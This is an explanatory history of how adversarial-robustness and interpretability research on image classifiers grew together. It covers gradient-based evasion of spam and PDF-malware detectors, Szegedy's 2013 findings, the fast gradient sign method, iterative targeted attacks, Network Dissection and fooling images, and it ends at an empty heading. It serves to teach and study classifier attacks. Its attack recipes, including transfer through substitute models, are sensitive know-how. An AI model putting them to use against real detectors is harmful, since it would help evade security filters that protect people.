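# How research on adversarial robustness and research on interpretability developed together

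## What the two lines of research study, and where each stood before 2013

Adversarial robustness and interpretability are two lines of research on neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most current image recognition and language systems. Robustness is the degree to which a network keeps giving correct outputs when its inputs change, whether by chance or through an attack. Adversarial robustness concerns the changes an attacker makes. Interpretability is the study of what a trained network has learned and how it computes its outputs. Since 2013 the two lines of research have shared procedures, results and, quite often, authors, and a handful of quantities recur in both.

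### A network with three pixels

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label from a fixed list. Most of the early classifiers in this history are convolutional networks. These became prominent in 2012, when one had an error rate of 16.4% on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, against 26.1% for the runner-up. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) gives those figures and describes the usual design. Each layer slides a set of learned filters across the output of the layer below, sets negative results to zero and often keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The last layer turns the result into a probability for each class.

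A far smaller network has the main working parts. Let an image have three pixels, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and let the network tell class A from class B. Between input and output sits one layer of two units. A unit is one neuron or, in a convolutional network, one channel, meaning one filter applied across the whole image. Its output for a given input is its activation. Here the two activations are:

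u₁ = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃)

u₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃)

The network combines the activations u₁ and u₂ into a score, g = 2u₁ − u₂ − 0.1, and outputs A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. For the image (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), the activations are 0.7 and 1.1, so the score is 0.2 and the network outputs A by a narrow margin. The function 1/(1 + e^−g) turns the score into a probability, about 0.55 for A.

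The multipliers in these formulas are the network's weights, which are set by training. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is on a labelled example. The loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, so here the loss is 0.60 if the image really is an A. Training computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this across many images.

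The input gradient is the derivative of the score or the loss with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed. For this image, the gradient of the score is 2·(1, 2, −1) − (−1, 1, 2) = (3, 3, −4), so brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, and brightening the third by 0.01 lowers it by 0.04. The gradient of the loss is a constant multiple of this, about (−1.35, −1.35, 1.80). A unit whose sum falls below zero contributes nothing to the gradient, so the same network can have quite different gradients at different images.

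### The size of a change

A perturbation is the list of changes added to the pixels. Moving every pixel by 0.05 in whichever direction lowers the score changes the image to (0.45, 0.35, 0.65) and the score to −0.3, so the network now answers B. If the picture is still an A, the changed image is an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly and on purpose so that a network gets it wrong. Adding 0.15 to the third pixel alone also makes the network answer B, with a score of −0.4.

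Which of these changes is smaller depends on the norm, the rule for combining the changes to individual pixels into one size. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

| Perturbation | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.05, −0.05, +0.05) | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.05 | −0.3 |
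| (0, 0, +0.15) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.4 |

The choice of distance measure also matters for real images. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared distances in MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten digits. Leaving out the 1s, he found a 4 and a 9 that are 2.83 apart in L2. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moves a 4 a distance of 4.8, but it remains a 4. An L2 limit large enough to allow the noise would therefore also let an attacker change a 4 into a 9. An L-infinity limit of 0.3 would allow the noise but not that change, since the nearest pair of different digits by that measure were 0.76 apart. Most work on adversarial images in 2018 used L-infinity.

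### What counts as success

Research on robustness measures how often an attacker working within a stated limit can make a classifier fail. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, the security researchers Biggio and Roli (2017) recommend plotting accuracy against the largest perturbation the attacker may use. A classifier that is more accurate on clean data can lose accuracy faster as the perturbation grows. They also recommend that the attacker use the full perturbation allowed and make the classifier highly confident in the wrong answer. In their view, finding the smallest change that flips a label measures a classifier's sensitivity but is a weak test of its security.

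Accuracy under attack is usually only an upper bound on robustness, because a stronger attack may lower it. The budget is also partly a convenience. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", explains that a norm limit lets researchers assume the altered image keeps the original's label, so they don't have to ask people to label every attack. He calls the resulting contest a toy game for basic research, far from most practical security problems, and prefers a wider definition under which an adversarial example need not involve a small change.

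Interpretability research studies what a unit responds to, or which parts of an input an output depends on, and around 2013 it had no comparable numerical measure. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues tried three ways of visualizing units in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) and conceded that they had no objective measure for choosing among them. The review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) still listed subjectivity as a major limitation, because the people judging the pictures were typically the people who had invented the method. A claim about what a unit detects was therefore much harder to refute than a claim of robustness, which a better attack could disprove.

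### From spam filters to neural networks

The security work began with classifiers that people were trying to evade. Domingos (2004) wrote in *Adversarial Classification* that almost all data mining assumes the data arise independently of whoever is mining them. Spammers and fraudsters break that assumption by adapting to a filter once it is in use. The filter's performance then drops, and in 2004 the only remedy was to rebuild it by hand, repeatedly.

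Many of the filters in these early studies were linear, meaning they gave each word a weight and summed the weights to score a message. An attacker could misspell the words that counted most heavily towards spam and add words typical of legitimate mail. *Adversarial Learning*, by Lowd and Meek, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. It measured each attack by a weighted sum of the absolute changes to the message, in effect an L1 norm with a separate weight for each word. Defenders responded by spreading the filter's weights more evenly, so that a spammer had to alter more words. By 2006 other researchers had sorted attacks into those that corrupt the training data and those that target a trained classifier.

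Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist attacks better than linear ones. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files succeeded for only 0.025% of the files. They attributed this to the classifier's complexity. Biggio and Roli instead attribute it to the attack, which suited linear classifiers but was too crude for nonlinear ones.

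Šrndić and Laskov were themselves among the authors of the paper that overturned the hope, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, which came out in 2013 and went online as a preprint in 2017. The attacker starts from a malicious sample and repeatedly steps down the input gradient of the classifier's score, staying within a maximum distance of the original. For a linear classifier the gradient is just the list of weights, the same at every input. For a network with one layer of smooth units, Biggio and colleagues wrote it out with the chain rule:

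∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ

Here δₖ is the activation of unit k, vₖᵢ the weight from input i to that unit, and wₖ the weight from the unit to the output. The terms g(1 − g) and δₖ(1 − δₖ) are the slopes of the smooth functions. This is the calculation that gave (3, 3, −4) above, with smooth curves in place of the cut-off at zero.

They first tried the attack on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The altered 3 looked only faintly like a 7, but the classifier reliably classified it as a 7. The PDF experiment was more realistic. The detector counted keywords in a file, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear support vector machine, then a standard classifier. An attacker who had never seen the detector's weights did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files.

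Neural networks seemed much harder to attack, largely because the attack itself was weak. Their score was almost flat far from the boundary between the classes, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled. The attack worked far better when Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the sample towards known legitimate files. Goodfellow later described a similar problem, gradient masking, in which a proposed defence hides the useful gradient but leaves the decision boundary as insecure as before.

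The attack also drew on interpretability research. Biggio and colleagues say it was inspired by a technique from about ten years earlier, in Golland's *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers*. Golland had trained a classifier to separate brain scans of schizophrenia patients from those of healthy people by the shape of the hippocampus. The label alone was of little use to medical researchers, who needed to know how the shapes differed. So she looked for the small change that would move a given shape towards the other group while altering as little else as possible. For linear classifiers and one common nonlinear family, the direction of this change is exactly the input gradient. Plotted on the surface of the hippocampus, the change was concentrated in the bulbous head. Golland needed to exclude irrelevant changes because they would have spoiled the explanation, whereas an attacker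 can include them as long as the label changes.

### Pictures of what networks learn

Researchers had long drawn the weights of a network's first layer as small images, since those weights connect directly to pixels. Deeper units can't be drawn as simply, so Erhan and colleagues used the gradient to search for the input that most activates a chosen unit. On digits and on photographic patches of 12 by 12 pixels, most of nine random starting points led to roughly the same image for a given unit, and some third-layer units in the digit networks produced shapes like partly formed numerals. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer converged on one image. They compared the approach to neuroscientists' study of single neurons and expected it to have similar limits.

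Zeiler and Fergus studied full-scale networks, with eight layers and 1.3 million training photographs. Their method keeps one activation, sets the others in its layer to zero and runs the network's operations backwards to reconstruct an image. The results suggested that features, the properties of the input that a network responds to, form a hierarchy. The second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects. One fifth-layer channel responded to photographs that seemed to have little in common, but the reconstruction showed that it was responding to the grass behind the objects.

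The pictures revealed faults in the first two layers of the 2012 network, and using smaller filters moved in finer steps improved its accuracy. The researchers also slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the network's output at each position. Covering a Pomeranian's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and if a ball in the picture stayed visible while the face was covered, the network answered "tennis ball". Like an adversarial attack, this experiment perturbs the input, but the change is large and visible rather than tiny, and no attacker chooses it.

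A month later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, displayed the input gradient as an image. They reasoned that, near a given image, a network's score for a class is roughly a linear function whose weights are the gradient, so the size of each entry indicates how much that pixel matters. Plotting the absolute values gives a saliency map, which takes only one backward pass through the network to compute. For colour images, they used the largest value across the three colour channels. They also showed that the reversal used by Zeiler and Fergus is equivalent to computing a gradient, except in how it handles the step that sets negatives to zero.

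They also read the map as marking the pixels that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most". An attacker could use the same description to choose which pixels to change. For the three-pixel image, the saliency map is (3, 3, 4), which shows that the third pixel matters most. The map omits the minus sign on the 4, which an attacker needs in order to know whether to raise or lower that pixel.

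Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to locate objects in a public competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which, unlike their system, was trained on marked object positions. But the error rate only measures whether a map falls on the object. If a network recognises cows by the grass around them, a map that accurately showed this would score worse.

### One history or two

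Security researchers and vision researchers used the same derivative within a year of each other. This is weak evidence of a link between the fields, since anyone who studies a differentiable function is likely to try its gradient. The reference lists suggest that the two groups worked separately. Biggio and colleagues cite nothing on visualising the units of networks, and Simonyan and colleagues cite no security research. Golland's technique, however, is evidence that ideas passed from explanation to attack. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, is also evidence of exchange, because it dealt with both the meaning of units and adversarial examples and had Erhan and Fergus among its authors.

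The relationship between the two lines of research from 2013 on could fit any of three descriptions. They may have merged, in which case the same people would ask one question, publish in the same places and accept the same tests of success. They may have exchanged tools, in which case each would keep its own question, but a procedure or finding from one would change what the other could do. Or they may have developed separately, using similar mathematics but learning little from each other.

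## The 2013 paper that reported both unreadable units and adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by seven researchers from Google, New York University, the University of Montreal and Facebook, appeared in December 2013. Its claim about interpretability was that a single unit in a network's upper layers is no more meaningful than a random mixture of units. Its claim about robustness was that a change too small to see can make a network mislabel an image. Ten years later the paper was runner-up for the first test-of-time award at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, according to NYU's *Runner up for test-of-time award at ICLR '24*. The claim about small changes has held up much better than the claim about units.

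### Comparing units with random directions

Erhan's visualisations and those of Zeiler and Fergus examined networks one unit at a time, which makes sense only if single units are a good place to look for meaning. To check this, Szegedy and colleagues treated all the activations in a layer as one list of numbers, φ(x), for an image x. For unit i, they searched images that the network had not seen in training for the ones that maximise

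⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩

where eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. The angle brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add", so the result is just the activation of unit i. Then they replaced eᵢ with a list of random numbers, v, and searched again. For the three-pixel network, whose activations were (0.7, 1.1), the first unit gives 0.7, while the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.42 + 0.88 = 1.30. A unit is one axis of the space of activations, and v is an arbitrary direction through the same space.

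Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most activated single units with those that most activated random directions in activation space. They did this for a small network trained on MNIST and for AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The images for a unit usually had something in common, such as white flowers for one AlexNet unit. But the images for random directions also had something in common, such as white dogs, and by eye the two sets looked equally meaningful. They concluded that in the upper layers the space as a whole carries the meaning, and that individual units have no special status. Research on word vectors had already suggested this, and later work on superposition returned to the idea that directions carry meaning.

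The evidence that individual units are no more meaningful than random directions was thin: a few rows of pictures, with no score and no count of how often a theme appeared. A person who looks at a handful of similar photographs will nearly always find a theme, and many directions in an upper layer will yield similar photographs because the layer already groups similar images. The comparison could show that random directions are not meaningless, but not that they are as meaningful as units.

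### The smallest change that alters the label

For the other claim, Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label l and looked for the smallest perturbation r that would make the network f assign it:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here m is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps each one between black and white. This search fixes the outcome and minimises the distance, whereas Biggio and colleagues had set a maximum distance and moved the classifier's score as far as possible within it.

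Nobody can solve the problem exactly for a deep network, so they solved an easier one:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss is small when the network confidently gives the wrong label l, and the constant c sets how heavily changes to the image are penalised. For each c, Szegedy et al. ran L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, and they searched over c for a solution that the network labelled l. This method finds the smallest perturbation if the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the distances they report are upper limits, and smaller perturbations may exist.

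The method worked on every network and every image they tried. They measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel, √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/m). Over 64 images, the average distortion needed to fool AlexNet was 0.006508. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, that is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. In the examples they published, which they say they picked at random, AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

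They then tested the altered images on other classifiers. For MNIST they used six. Three were linear classifiers that differed in how heavily training penalised large weights (the penalty is λ). Two were networks with two layers each, of 100 units in one network and 200 in the other. The sixth was built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. Each row below is a set of altered images, and each column gives one classifier's error rate on those images.

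| Images altered to fool | Linear, λ = 0.0001 | Linear, λ = 0.01 | Linear, λ = 1 | 100-unit layers | 200-unit layers | Autoencoder | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.062 |
| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% | 0.1 |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% | 0.14 |
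| 100-unit layers | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% | 0.058 |
| 200-unit layers | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% | 0.086 |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 5% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.1 |
| Random noise, 0.3 | 15.6% | 11.3% | 22.7% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% | 0.3 |

Examples made for one classifier often fool another, which is called transfer. Some of the error rates overstate this effect. The linear classifier with λ = 1 misread 21% of the images made for another model, but it also gets about a fifth of ordinary test digits wrong, so this result shows almost no transfer. The network with 100-unit layers gives clearer evidence. It misread 20.3% of the images made for a similar but larger network, but none of the images with noise of 0.1 and only 5% of those with noise of 0.3, even though the noise changed the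 images more in both cases. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, as the larger network misread only 6.6% of the images made for the smaller one.

Szegedy and colleagues also split the MNIST training set in half and trained a network of the same design on each half. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the images altered to fool the first, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. When they scaled the perturbations up to a distortion of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. The networks had no training images in common, so the weakness can't come only from quirks of one training set.

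Random noise has to be much larger to do similar damage. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable to people, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are like the rational numbers, so rare that a test set almost never includes one but so dense that there is one near almost every image. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, a set of reading-group notes from November 2014, suggested a more mundane explanation. Even ten million training images leave big gaps around each image, so nothing in training makes a network behave smoothly at small scales, and the network is doing what its designers trained it to do. Neither idea explains why two networks would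 make the same mistake on the same adversarial example.

### How the two findings came to share a paper

Szegedy's account of the paper's origin suggests that the researchers did not set out to study unreadable units and adversarial examples as one problem, which makes the paper weaker evidence that the two lines of research began together. In an interview some years later with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, he said he had found the adversarial examples in 2011 and left them "in my drawer" for almost two years. He and his manager had planned a paper about them with a title like "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", but he said he was too lazy to write it. Then Wojciech Zaremba proposed a joint paper collecting various curious properties of networks. Other contributors dropped out because they thought their results weren't interesting enough, and the paper ended up mostly about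 adversarial examples. Szegedy said that if he had known this would happen, he would have written it with Zaremba or alone and called it "Adversarial Examples".

Parts of the story can be checked. The published paper's section on adversarial examples is headed "Blind Spots in Neural Networks". Goodfellow, a co-author, has a 2012 e-mail from Yoshua Bengio about the work, so the finding was circulating well before the paper, though the e-mail can't confirm the 2011 date. On this account, the two claims were paired almost by accident.

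Adversarial examples may have begun as a failed visualisation. According to Chadha's notes on a Stanford lecture, *What are adversarial examples?* (2020), Szegedy was trying to understand how a convolutional network works by using the gradient to turn a picture of one object into another. He expected to see the new object take shape, but the network changed its answer while the picture seemed to stay the same. These notes are second-hand, however, and Szegedy does not mention any such experiment in the interview excerpts that Scale AI published.

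The author list is firmer evidence, because Erhan had published the 2009 study of units, Fergus had just published the reconstructions with Zeiler, and Goodfellow had also worked on measuring what units respond to. The paper cites this work, but its section on adversarial examples opens with the criticism that inspecting units had done little more than confirm existing intuitions. The paper recommends studying the whole network's behaviour instead, and presents the search for small perturbations as one way to do so. So researchers who had worked on visualisation helped present adversarial examples as a way to examine networks, even if nobody planned the combination. This looks more like an exchange between the two lines of research than a merger. The paper does not argue that unreadable units cause adversarial examples, or the reverse.

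### Network Dissection's reply on units

The claim about units went more than three years without a numerical test. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) supplied one in *Network Dissection*, where they quoted the 2013 claim as the default view they meant to re-examine.

They first assembled images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of 1,197 concepts appears. The concepts range from colours and textures to objects such as lamps. For each unit, they recorded its activation at every position in every image and set a threshold that the activation exceeds only 0.5% of the time. They treated the regions above the threshold as marking where the unit's concept appears. For each concept, they scored how well these regions matched the ones people had marked by dividing the area where the two overlap by the total area that either covers. A unit with a score above 0.04 counts as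 a detector for its best-matching concept, and a layer's score is the number of different concepts that its units detect.

Raising or lowering the threshold of 0.04 changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. A unit with a low score can also be useful. In Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, a unit that scored only 0.09 for airplanes could separate airplanes from other objects in a different set of photographs with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

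To test the 2013 claim, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activation space of the 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, so that each new coordinate was a random mixture of the original units. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. In the three-pixel network, rotating the activations (0.7, 1.1) by 45 degrees gives (1.27, 0.28). Rotating the output weights (2, −1) in the same way gives (0.71, −2.12), and the score is still 0.2. A network can therefore compute the same function with either set of coordinates.

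The number of detected concepts fell by 80%, when it should have stayed about the same if random directions were as meaningful as units. Smaller rotations produced smaller drops. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, repeated the test and found a significant drop for both networks it examined. In the blog post *network dissection*, Bau (2017) wrote that the result "contradicts prevailing wisdom" and called it a hint that networks may divide up problems in ways people can understand.

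This refutes the strong claim that units are no different from random directions, at least for these networks and this list of concepts. It leaves open whether units are the best directions to look at, since a concept might lie along a particular mixture of several units that a random rotation would almost never find. The method also misses concepts that people can recognise but the dataset lacks. In the first layer, raters accepted only 37% of the method's labels for units they found interpretable, compared with 71% in the fifth.

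A network may not rely on the units that people can read. Morcos and colleagues had removed units one at a time and found that those most specific to one class mattered little for overall accuracy, which suggested that studying them could mislead. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the removals and looked at each class separately. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered a network's accuracy over 365 kinds of place only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing random directions did less damage to particular classes. Training with dropout, which switches off random units, spread the information about each class across many units and left far fewer that matched a concept.

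In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues applied these methods to adversarial examples. They altered a photograph of a ski resort so that a network classified it as a bedroom, then examined the four units that mattered most for each class. The attack had weakened the detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees and strengthened those for beds, sofas and people's heads, although the picture looked unchanged. Across more than 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were the ones most important to the original and target classes. This is partly inevitable, since an attack can change the answer only through units that affect it. The labels are still useful because they describe the error in words that a person can check against the photograph.

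### The linear explanation

The 2013 paper left the cause of adversarial examples unsettled. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that they occur because deep networks are too linear, though many researchers had suspected excessive nonlinearity.

Their argument starts with a linear classifier that has inputs x and weights w. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by a fixed amount:

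w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

If an attacker may change each input by at most ε, the most damaging perturbation is η = ε·sign(w), which raises inputs with positive weights by ε and lowers those with negative weights by ε. This increases the score by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight. The effect therefore grows with n, even though the perturbation's L-infinity size stays at ε.

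If a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs with a mean absolute weight of 0.1, changing every input by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score shifts it by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10. Each input contributes only 0.001 on average, but together they can move the score from −5 to 5, which takes the probability of a class from under 1% to over 99%. If each input instead moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel, because the signs of the changes are unrelated to the signs of the weights. If every weight has size 0.1, the typical shift is then 0.01 × 0.1 × √10,000 = 0.1, a hundredth as large. This explains why Gaussian noise was weaker than adversarial perturbations in the 2013 experiments.

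A shift of 10 changes the answer only if the original score was within 10 of the boundary, and the original score can also grow as inputs are added. With many inputs, small changes to each can add up to a large shift, but whether it is large enough to change the answer depends on the scores that a trained classifier gives to real images.

Deep networks are not linear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that their designers keep them nearly linear because that makes them easier to train. A unit that sets negative sums to zero, for instance, is exactly linear wherever its sum is positive. So an attack designed for linear models should also work on deep networks. Their fast gradient sign method replaces the weights with the input gradient of the loss J:

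η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ)

The fast gradient sign method takes a single gradient calculation, whereas the 2013 search needed a long optimisation for every image. In the earlier three-pixel network, the loss gradient for class A was (−1.35, −1.35, 1.80). With ε = 0.05, the method therefore gives (−0.05, −0.05, +0.05), the same change that moved the score from 0.2 to −0.3. The method keeps only the signs of the gradient's entries, whereas a saliency map keeps only their sizes.

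With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, where people can still read the digits, a linear classifier with ten outputs misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a convolutional network had an error rate of 87.15% with ε = 0.1. For an ImageNet network, a change of 0.007 per pixel value, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, changed the label of an example photograph.

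The simplest experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues bears most directly on interpretability, because it shows that knowing every weight in a model does not make its behaviour readable, even when the model has only one layer. They trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and their attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The weights of such a classifier fully describe how it decides, and their signs give the best possible attack. Yet they reported that an observer would not readily connect the picture of those signs with 3s and 7s.

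The success of a linear attack that needs little computation is good evidence that networks are close to linear over these distances. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored template, resisted the attack. According to Chadha's notes, shallow versions of these networks are not very accurate and deep ones are very hard to train. That fits the trade-off Goodfellow and colleagues proposed between ease of training and resistance to attack. They also trained a maxout network on adversarial examples that were continually regenerated, which cut its error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. They noted in passing that the trained weights had become "significantly more localized and interpretable".

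Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Goodfellow later showed that two linear classifiers trained on different subsets of 3s and 7s had learned similar weights, so a perturbation aimed at one would also work on the other. He credits the 2013 paper with the first observation of transfer, although Biggio and colleagues had already evaded a PDF detector with files designed to fool a substitute model. Researchers later found transfer between different kinds of model, such as support vector machines and decision trees, and attackers learned to improve their odds by fooling several networks at once. In 2016 experiments that Goodfellow describes, images built to fool four ImageNet networks reduced the accuracy of a fifth, which the attacker had not used, to between 0% and 6%. The perturbations were about ten times larger than those that fooled AlexNet in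 2013. If separately trained networks share their mistakes, the mistakes may reflect something in the data, and researchers later treated transfer as evidence that adversarial examples exploit real features.

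## Changing an image by gradient, to show what a unit detects or to fool the network

Activation maximisation, the 2009 method for visualising units, is nearly the same algorithm as a targeted attack, which tries to make a network give one particular wrong answer. Both keep the network's weights fixed, compute the gradient of a chosen output with respect to the pixels, change the pixels slightly to raise that output, and repeat. They differ mainly in the starting image and in how far the image may change.

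### The two procedures as algorithms

Erhan and colleagues searched for the image x that maximises a unit's activation h while keeping a fixed L2 length ρ:

x* = arg max h(x) subject to ‖x‖₂ = ρ

They started from random pixel values between 0 and 1 and, after every gradient step, rescaled the image to the average norm of the images in the dataset. Without this limit, higher contrast alone could keep raising the activation. They ran the search from nine random starts, stopping each run when the activation had almost stopped rising, and kept the image with the highest activation. They let pixel values go outside the range of real images because restricting them made the digit pictures worse. When they fed the finished images back into the network, each one mostly activated the unit they had made it for.

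*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes a targeted attack that repeats the fast gradient sign step. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, writes it as

x′₀ = x, x′ᵢ₊₁ = Clip_ε{x′ᵢ − α·sign(∇ₓ loss(x′ᵢ, t))}

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. The target t is the class to which the network gives the lowest probability, so a successful attack makes the network mistake a dog for an airplane, for example, rather than for a dog of a similar breed. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), the network misclassified more than 99% of the images altered this way, compared with 63% to 69% after a single untargeted step.

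| | Activation maximisation | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Starting image | Random pixels | A real image |
| Quantity to raise | One unit's activation | The log-probability of a chosen wrong class |
| Step | Along the gradient | Along the signs of the gradient |
| Constraint | Fixed L2 length for the whole image | Every pixel within ε of the starting image |
| Stopping rule | The activation stops rising | A set number of steps |

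The repeated attack and Erhan's method both enforce their constraints by projection, which moves an image to the nearest permitted point. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Madry and colleagues pointed out that the untargeted version of the attack is projected gradient descent, a standard method that takes a gradient step and then projects. Erhan's rescaling projects onto a sphere instead of a small box around a photograph.

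Visualising a unit and fooling a network also have similar objectives, because a class score is the activation of an output unit. Simonyan and colleagues used activation maximisation on these units to make an artificial image representative of each class. People who want a picture usually maximise the raw score rather than the probability. *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018) explains that the probability of a class also rises when the scores of the other classes fall, so maximising it can produce an image with nothing typical of the class, which is a problem for visualisation but not for an attacker.

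In the three-pixel network, suppose both procedures aim for class B and start from (0.5, 0.4, 0.6). If each pixel must stay within 0.05 of its starting value, the search ends at (0.45, 0.35, 0.65), the adversarial example from before, with a score of −0.3. If the pixels may take any value from 0 to 1, it ends at (0, 0.5, 1), with a score of −2.6 and a 93% probability of B. Most other starting images lead to this same image, which shows that the network's typical B is dark on the left and bright on the right. In a network with more than 150,000 input values, searching the full range of pixel values produces an image that is much harder to interpret.

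### Unrecognisable images with near-certain labels

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a network would assign to a class with high confidence. They hoped the images would be recognisable, but most were not. They called these fooling images.

They used LeNet, a small network trained on MNIST, and a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Two of their three search methods were evolutionary. Both mutated images at random and, for each class, kept the image that had received the highest confidence so far. One started from noise and mutated pixels independently. The other mutated a small pattern-generating network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. People had already used such networks to breed recognisable pictures by hand, so this second method could in principle have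 produced recognisable pictures too.

| Network | What evolves | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

AlexNet was about as confident in its label for a typical evolved pattern as for a real photograph it classified correctly, where its median confidence was 86.7%. Its median across all real photographs was 60.3%. Even the weakest search on AlexNet, which evolved each pixel independently, found images that the network labelled with at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes.

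The third method was gradient ascent. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet image plus a trace of noise and followed the gradient of a class's probability until that probability reached 99.99%. The results were again mostly unrecognisable. A penalty on large pixel values made them somewhat clearer and lowered the average confidence to 98.6%. Evolution, which uses no gradients, also produced strange images that the network scored highly, so a defect in the gradient can't fully explain the high scores.

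Their explanation was that a classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, but not how probable the image itself is. It has to divide the whole space of possible images, and the region it assigns to starfish may be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. An image deep inside that region can get a confident label without resembling any photograph. To find such an image, a search only has to produce the features that separate a class from the others. The evolved starfish image combined the blue of water with the orange of a starfish, and the baseball image had red stitching on white.

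Many of the images repeated one element. Removing some copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly, and the researchers inferred that networks tend to learn parts and textures instead of the overall structure of objects.

The images also transferred to other networks. When two AlexNets differed only in their random starting weights, about 64% of the images evolved on one got the same label from the other. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design, the share was about 20%. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would match the label 0.1% of the time.

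Retraining with an extra class for fooling images didn't help LeNet, even after 15 rounds. On AlexNet, it cut the median confidence on newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of pattern generator into the new class, so it had learned to detect that style of image, which is much narrower than learning to give strange inputs low confidence.

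The paper reports no experiment with human viewers, so "unrecognisable" is the researchers' own judgement. They conceded that some images made sense once a person knew the label, and suggested that the evolutionary search could also be used to visualise features. A fooling image can therefore be used to attack a classifier or to show which features it relies on.

### Where the noise comes from

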